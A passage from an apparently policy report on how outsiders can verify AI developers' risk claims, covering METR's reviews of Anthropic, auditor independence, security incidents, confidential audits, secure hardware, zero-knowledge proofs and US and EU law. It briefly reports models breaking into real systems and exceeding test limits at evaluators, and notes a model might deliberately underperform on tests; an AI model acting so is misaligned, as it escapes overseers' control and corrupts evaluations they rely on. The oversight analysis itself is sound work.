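Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the assessment nevertheless led many readers to expect very powerful AI sooner. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He says one of its central conclusions is that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and he regrets that Anthropic redacted material on this point. The conclusion about bottlenecks may be the assessment's most consequential finding, and it is among the hardest for readers to check.

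Liam Byrne, a recipient who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the complete text on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

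Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. The objection is reasonable, since Anthropic's stated worry was about other AI developers. However, a committee might leak the material, and its members would need expert help to interpret what had left METR unsure.

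The November assessment mostly gave its recipients METR's word in addition to Anthropic's, because almost all the evidence came from Anthropic's records and employees, and almost nobody else can examine it. METR's word still has some value, because METR has shown that it will reject an argument it finds weak. It rejected one in May, over the survey, and criticised Anthropic's wording in November.

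METR's record on the overall ratings is less informative. In the 2025 pilot, in May and again in November, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low or very low. It may well have been right each time. But nobody has yet seen METR publicly call a risk high when Anthropic had called it low, so recipients can't tell from these cases how likely it would be to do so.

### Anthropic's terms, and whether METR is independent

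In October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic would not pay METR for the work, would have no veto over what METR published, and could redact only material in set categories.

The main improvement on the arrangement for the October review is that the veto is gone. Limiting the categories may matter less. In the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it said it made cuts to protect commercially sensitive information. Protecting trade secrets was already one of its standing reasons for redacting risk reports. If the new categories also include trade secrets, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts again.

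A month before the announcement, SE Gyges had questioned METR's whole relationship with Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), raising concerns about METR's independence, its staffing, and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access.

METR is more financially independent than the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees from the plants they inspected. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that AI companies have given METR access to their models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR would lose this benefit if relations broke down, though the benefit is smaller than a fee. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months,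 so it could presumably pay for a good deal of computing itself.

An assessor's independence depends on more than money. An organisation that exists to assess the most advanced AI needs access from developers, so it has a reason to avoid quarrels that would end that access. Its staff also belong to the same small professional community as the people they assess. METR does publish its disagreements, and the opening paragraph of its November review spelled out how much Anthropic had cut, which an assessor reluctant to criticise the company would have been unlikely to do. But an assessor could be frank about particular arguments and still hesitate to deliver a verdict that would make the company stop inviting it, and no published review can rule this out.

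The numbers support the objection about staffing. Estimating one quantity at one company took half a person-year, and six people could hardly check every claim in a 186-page risk report, let alone repeat the tests behind it. But a larger team would help only if it had more to look at. In the October review, the reviewers had only the company's text to work from, which would still have been true with ten more reviewers.

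Giving more people access also increases the risk that secrets will leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believed no sensitive information was lost. A developer can cite such incidents as a legitimate reason to limit the information an assessor takes away.

Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is the hardest point to answer. The plants in Gujarat could not dismiss the auditors assigned to them, and a court order required them to be audited. Anthropic chose METR, agreed the terms with it and can withdraw, and the White House accord that Anthropic signed in September is also voluntary. Publicity gives some protection, because people would notice and draw conclusions if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable finding. But Anthropic could instead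 refuse more individual requests or answer them more slowly. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect, and METR would have to decide whether each small refusal was worth making public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from talking to employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

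All three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

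It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company that gives an outside assessor access to secrets needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. A company could also use the same rules to punish someone for telling an assessor something unwelcome. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR and what they were allowed to send, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

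Despite the dispute, METR published its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring 13 days later. The dispute's effect on later interviews may be harder to see. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor have good reason to say less, and the assessor can't easily distinguish them from employees who have nothing to report.

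## Ways to check claims without publishing secrets

Companies limit what their employees may tell an assessor partly because some of the information would be dangerous or valuable to others. This is developers' best argument against a duty of access. Opening models, data or methods to an assessor could help attackers and rivals, expose customers' conversations, and let thieves steal the information from the assessor as well. If checking a risk claim creates more danger than leaving it unchecked, the developer has a good reason to refuse.

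### What can go wrong

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how giving outsiders access to a model can leak secrets. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them. Even access that looks harmless, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, may let an outsider work out details of its size and design. People who assess several companies can also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

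An assessor can be easier to steal from than a developer. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a bug silently turned off the login check. An attacker got in, asked an agent for METR's access key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations also use a lot of credits, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check.

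In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally let people query unpublished data through its public website. The database should have held only data from public models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw. It concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident.

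In March, separating secrets worked as intended. The attacker got only a key to public models, because METR had given that researcher nothing more sensitive. In May the separation had failed, and the data stayed safe because the attackers did not find the flaw.

Testing can also harm people outside both organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems began with a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards so that the evaluator could measure their capabilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models' activity had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its external testing partners.

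AI developers can lose secrets even if they keep outside assessors away. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The relevant risk from an assessor is therefore the risk it adds to what the company already faces.

### Good reasons for secrecy and convenient ones

Charnock and colleagues count as a security risk the damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. That harm is real, but much of the purpose of checking is to let the public find out about such behaviour.

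Developers have better reasons to protect other material. Publishing a method for making a virus, or a way around a filter, could get people killed. Publishing customers' conversations would violate their privacy. Publishing training methods would help rivals, and might also speed up the development of dangerous models. But these are mostly reasons not to publish, and they don't justify refusing access to an assessor who agrees to keep the material secret, unless the material is likely to leak.

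How strictly information is protected should depend on the harm a leak would cause. A developer can't recall stolen model weights, so it may reasonably insist that they never leave its own servers. It would need a different reason to withhold the dates on its test logs from outside reviewers.

A developer that judges whether its own reasons for withholding information are good enough has the same conflict of interest as when it makes the risk claim. Readers of METR's reports, for example, couldn't tell whether the redactions protected safety or commercial advantage. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access, and an arbitrator or a standards body to settle disputes over redaction. They think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already allow.

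An arbitrator would have to see the disputed material, but showing it to one more careful reader is much less risky than publishing it. If the arbitrator rejected a developer's security reason for refusing, and the developer still refused, recipients could reasonably suspect that the developer was hiding something.

### Assessors who see the secrets and report the conclusion

The oldest solution is to let a few trustworthy people see the confidential material and tell everyone else what they concluded. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and auditors take less on trust at each successive level.

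| Level | What auditors get | What they take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; prompting with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable already |
| 2: moderate | Several months; a partial view of the model's internals; samples of test logs; staff interviews | That the parts they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
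| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous access; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; physical tests of the hardware | Very little, since auditors assume a well-funded company may be trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

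METR's autumn work at Anthropic was like a level 2 audit in its length and its use of interviews, but level 2 auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's tests.

Brundage and colleagues consider audits at levels 3 and 4, which are designed to catch a dishonest developer, not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The main difficulty is completeness, because the auditor has to be confident that nobody has turned off a safety feature with a tiny change or carried a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. A level 2 audit would have missed the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters if it had sampled other systems.

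Auditors can protect a developer's secrets in fairly ordinary ways, such as working on its premises or on laptops it monitors, and dividing the most sensitive material so that no one person sees all of it. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. American regulators place inspectors inside large banks and nuclear power plants.

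Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An auditor asked to sign such a statement about Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could have compared that claim with the private version and refused to sign.

### When developers want outside assessment

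Developers have described a narrower role for assessors. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sets out its members' practices and supports outside assessment "where appropriate". Assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or over a threshold might also benefit from independent testing.

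The association also expects assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and METR's experience makes that hard to dispute. Its advice that developers provide only the "minimum information necessary" is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what is necessary, usually before anyone knows where the problem is. The association lists training data among the material to protect, but in the hidden-motive experiments AI agents rarely found the motive without access to that data.

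Brundage and colleagues would let level 3 auditors examine any area that concerned them. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of assessment largely to the developer. That could work if the developer acted in good faith, but recipients would have little protection if it used its discretion to keep assessors away from a problem.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents has limits, because they describe how safeguards are meant to work and may not show how they work in practice. It also recommends rerunning tests whose results are surprising, important to safety or close to a threshold. An assessor with limited time would learn more from those tests than from a random selection.

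### Supervised access for researchers

A developer can let researchers study a model closely without giving them a copy. Under this arrangement, often called structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Researchers send commands through an interface that might let them read the model's internal activity or train it a little further, but not download it. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to what each researcher needs, and a log of everything each researcher does. For confidential documents, they suggest supervised reading rooms.

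Other industries routinely use most of these precautions. The developer still has to provide staff to run them and enough time for the work, and time has been short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The security log records every command, which helps catch a thief but also shows the developer what the researcher is testing. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from watching, because a developer that knows the tests can prepare its next model for them. An independent organisation could hold the log and open it only if someone suspected a breach.

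In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to match precautions to risks. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. It covers six kinds of access, from sending prompts to examining training data and computing infrastructure, and rates how far each exposes a developer to dangers such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of loss. RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, which is notable because Google supported the project.

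### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Many researchers have no arrangement with a developer and test the products that anyone can use. Terms of service written to prevent misuse can also block this research, because a researcher trying to get past a filter looks much like a criminal doing the same. These researchers may lose their accounts or face legal action. Professional auditors also worry about being sued, because a company with far more money than most of them could take them to court over an honest finding that hurt its share price.

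Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that would protect testers from lawsuits and account closures. To qualify, researchers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and take no sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. The protection should still leave either the developer or the auditor liable for harm that the audit was meant to cover.

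Developers could offer much of the protection of a safe harbour now by publicly permitting researchers to test their systems and promising not to retaliate. Software companies already have similar policies for people who report security flaws. A safe harbour costs little and exposes almost no secrets, but it gives researchers no new access, so it would satisfy only the duty not to obstruct outside checks.

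### Running a test inside secure hardware

Some assessors have secrets too, such as test questions they don't want developers to train models on. Secure hardware can protect both sides. The developer puts its model into a sealed part of a computer, the assessor adds the questions, and a program they have both agreed on runs the test. Neither side can look inside, and only the agreed result, perhaps just a score, is released.

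Both sides need to know that the machine is running the agreed program and not one that copies the weights or invents the score. The hardware signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the code it is running, which is a short value calculated from that code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor can compare this fingerprint with the published one for the agreed program. If someone changes the code, the two no longer match.

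Brundage and colleagues say that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this method on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that Anthropic did not use in its products. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

The method also moves some of the trust to the chip maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that users have to rely on the chip maker's signing keys and internal software, and on nobody being able to infer secrets from the chip's physical behaviour. The method works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

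A recent experiment gives reason not to trust a service just because it uses secure hardware. A security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs only on secure hardware. Three providers are a very small sample, and a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected machine.

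### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs, which for an AI model are mainly the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular reply.

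Suppose a developer says its model can answer only 40 of an assessor's 200 questions about viruses. With a system like FlashProve, they could check this as follows:

1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. This is the commitment. It doesn't reveal the weights, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
2. The assessor sends the 200 questions.
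3. The developer's model answers them. For each answer, the developer also produces a proof that the committed weights generated that text in response to that question.
4. The assessor runs a checking program on an ordinary processor. If the developer used another model or edited an answer, the check fails.
5. The assessor marks the answers and counts 40 correct. Anyone who has the commitment, questions, answers and proofs can repeat the check.

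The proofs work, roughly, by encoding the whole record of the calculation so that one false step causes errors throughout the encoding. The developer must then reveal a few parts of the encoding that it can't choose in advance, and a false record would almost certainly show an error in one of them. Random numbers mixed into the encoding keep these parts from exposing the weights.

Developers of secret models need proofs that hide the model's weights, although hiding them takes extra work. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system that lacks this protection and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

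### What the proofs cost

Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters whose weights are public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one H100 chip |
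| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Computing time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

If each of the 200 questions, together with its answer, filled 1,024 tokens, the developer would need about half an hour on one chip to produce the proofs. They would take up 3.8 gigabytes, and the assessor could check them in about an hour. This is little work compared with even a light audit.

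Proving every reply would be far too expensive, because a service that used 1,000 chips to answer its customers would need about 72,000 more. But Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied, so an assessor could choose a random sample that the developer couldn't predict. If the developer had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

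A more serious limitation is that FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. That is enough for a short question, but not for a test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a network. Many of the most important tests for current models are long ones like this.

FlashProve also doesn't prove the exact calculation a commercial service runs. It uses whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals. Song explains that their results can diverge over long replies, so an honest provider may be unable to prove an answer its model gave. A missing proof would then be poor evidence of cheating.

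Song's own system checks random parts of the real calculation and allows for rounding, but under the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires more than six times as many samples. Song demonstrates the system mostly on models a small fraction of Maverick's size.

The software needs checking too. Anthropic's team used a program called Lean to verify the mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A fault in that program would worry a developer most, because it has to keep the weights hidden.

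Several groups are working on the problem, including Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues in *DeepProve* (2026). Verifying an international agreement to restrict AI training is harder. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools for it are not ready to deploy.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof would show that a particular model gave particular answers and therefore got a particular score, but not that the test measures danger. A proof could have confirmed OpenAI's virology score for o3 without revealing the improvement that SecureBio's retest found. A proof also couldn't show that a model hadn't recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

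It also covers only the model that the developer committed to. A developer could prove every answer from its public model while secretly running a more dangerous one internally. Detecting that second model would require records of the company's computing power, or employees willing to talk. Unlike secure hardware, a system such as FlashProve doesn't hide the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them.

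Proofs are most useful for narrow claims that both sides can specify exactly, such as the claim that the model an assessor tested is the one customers now use. Current audits leave this gap, and a proof could close it without anyone having to trust the developer or the assessor. But the developer and assessor have to decide in advance what to prove. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models because METR asked a follow-up question that neither had planned. To ask a question like that, an assessor has to see enough of the confidential material to notice that something is missing.

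## What laws and pledges require

No American law currently requires AI developers to let outside assessors check their claims. California requires developers to publish risk claims and forbids them to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and New York will impose similar rules from January 2027. The European Union (EU) goes further by giving its regulator a right to examine models.

### California's SB 53

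California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

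The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess its safeguards. The developer doesn't have to adopt any particular approach, so a company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. When a developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though there may have been none.

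If a developer promises in its framework to use assessors, the promise becomes enforceable, because the law requires the developer to follow its framework. The developer can drop the promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone is not a defence. If a developer vouched for a filter without knowing that it was off on some platforms, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have checked. Developers therefore have a legal reason to check their own claims.

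Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and would first need some reason to suspect that a claim was false. The law gives the state no express right to test a model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted material for five years. The attorney general could presumably demand that material in an investigation, but an insurer or a researcher could not.

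Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert the state to an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2. But the office doesn't get the evidence behind them, and they are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish yearly information about serious incidents without naming the companies, so nobody can use it to check a particular company's record.

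The enacted text mentions verification by outsiders once. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of who is covered, it must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". No such requirement applies to developers' claims about risk. The definitions also affect disclosure, because a developer owes no transparency report on a model below the computing threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, warns that more efficient training methods can weaken such thresholds.

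### What employees may reveal, and to whom

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

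These protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with authority to investigate, but not reports to outside assessors. Assessments like METR's rely partly on interviews with employees. An employee who tells METR that an official answer is wrong would have to rely on some other protection, such as California's general whistleblower law, which has its own conditions.

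SB 53 doesn't protect independent researchers either. It doesn't prohibit a developer from closing the account of someone who tests its filter.

### How the audit requirements disappeared

Legislators in California and New York wrote outside audits into their bills and later removed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

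Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended outside assessment in June 2025. They gave a reason that applies even to honest companies: what developers can disclose is limited by what they know, and developers alone don't fully understand the technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows how close this came to becoming law. The analysis, written for a July hearing, describes several provisions in the bill or in amendments that its sponsor had accepted:

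- From 2030, an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would receive "all information necessary".
- Developers would state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments.
- They would disclose how much access assessors had before a release, whether the assessors were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could reveal.
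- They would publish their assessments of risk from internal use.
- Contracts could not stop outside assessors from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities.

The enacted law contains none of these provisions. The disclosure rule would have been useful because it covered much of what a reader needs to judge an assessor, and easy to comply with because it required no new access to models.

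Opponents of mandatory audits had pointed out that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. The committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030, to give the market four years to grow. It compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. But under its proposal, auditors would have checked only whether developers followed their protocols and whether those protocols were clear enough to judge. Auditors could have confirmed that a company finished its tests on time without establishing whether "the risk is low" was true.

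New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with stronger terms. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, give the auditor "access to unredacted materials as necessary", and publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. The attorney general could ask for the full version. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", which would have helped with the problem Wan and colleagues found when they looked for reproducible results.

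According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, had already removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections in an amendment before the governor acted. Bores said existing state labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections. The California committee wrote in July 2025 that RAISE still required audits, but it linked to an earlier version of the bill, which probably explains the disagreement.

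Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that legislators replace much of it with California's wording. She signed the resulting amendments on March 27, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final text from the New York State Senate takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not require an audit. Like California's law, it bans misleading statements and requires developers to describe their use of third parties, but it adds that they must do so "in detail".

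New York's financial regulator will administer the law through a new office funded by developers. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could perhaps use that power to restore the rule on disclosing assessors' access, but the power to require reports does not clearly include sending in auditors.

### What a false claim would cost

The earlier deterrence formula gives the minimum probability of detection needed for these fines to stop a lie. Suppose a false claim is worth $100 million to a developer, perhaps because it lets a release go ahead on time.

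| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Detection chance needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 99% |
| RAISE, final version | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 99%, then 97% |
| RAISE, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 91%, then 77% |
| RAISE, as introduced, for a developer that had spent $1 billion on training frontier models | $50 million, then $150 million | 67%, then 40% |

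A state that runs no tests and hires no auditors is unlikely to catch as many as 99% of false claims, so the statutory fines alone can do little to deter a developer with this much at stake. But a court might count several violations, which would raise the total fine. If the developer sells shares to the public, investors could also sue over misleading statements in its offering documents, and the damages can be far larger than the fines. A finding that the company had lied would also hurt its reputation.

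The wording of the ban changed along with the fines. As introduced, RAISE forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements "or omissions". The final version drops both terms. It can therefore cover careless mistakes, which the earlier version would have excused, but it forbids leaving out a bad result only if the omission makes something the developer published misleading.

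### The European Union's right of access

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what it calls systemic risks. It also lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from developers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself when the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

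Developers that refuse access, or answer the Commission's requests with misleading information, risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. That fine would deter the lie worth $100 million if the chance of detection were above 14%. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026.

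Under this system, the developer doesn't choose who checks it and can't end the arrangement after a bad finding. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn only that it checked and whether it took action. The Commission can also choose not to examine a risk claim, which leaves that claim unchecked.

The Act's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more routine checks. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

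Under that chapter, developers have qualified independent evaluators test a model that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched early enough for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The second exception allows for the shortage of auditors that the Californian opponents pointed to, while keeping the requirement. It also gives a developer that doesn't want evaluators a reason not to search very hard.

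After release, signatories also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards. This is several steps up the ladder of access, but the developer decides which applicants to accept. Signatories also offer a limited safe harbour by promising not to take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules in good faith. The AI Office receives the full risk documentation, while the public gets at most a summary.

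### A legal right for researchers

European law already gives some independent researchers a right to internal data from large online platforms, though not from AI developers as such. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give "vetted researchers" the data they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, and to judge whether the company's countermeasures work.

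A national regulator vets the researchers, so the platform can't pick sympathetic ones. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Platforms can therefore raise the same objections that AI developers make to outside access, but the regulator decides whether to accept them.

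The Act's rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed procedure for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public on a platform, and companies resisted giving researchers access to that too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

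The early record mainly shows that enforcement was slow. Platforms with a clear legal duty still delayed, and researchers waited more than two years for a regulator to impose a fine. A similar right for AI would need deadlines and a regulator willing to enforce them. It would also need different safeguards, because the main concern with platform data is users' privacy, while access to an AI model could teach someone to make a virus or put the model's valuable weights at risk.

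### Government testing in secret

In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, President Trump directed a group led by the National Security Agency to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes that the order doesn't require the group to disclose how it assesses models. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. The public would then know less about the models than before, even as the government learned more.

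De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release and to keep some of its tests classified. But the government can keep the technical findings secret and still disclose other information. For decades, export-control rules have included public thresholds for when a product needs review, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants at least yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and a public explanation whenever a review leads to restrictions.

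In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the standards and structure of the process. They also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

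A developer could still tell customers that its model had completed the government's review. But customers who don't know the review's criteria or past results can't judge how often it would stop a dangerous model, so they can't tell how much its completion should reassure them. The review might make people safer anyway, if officials quietly persuaded developers to fix problems found during the review, but that wouldn't give anyone else grounds to believe a developer's claims about risk.

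### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) adds that it leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

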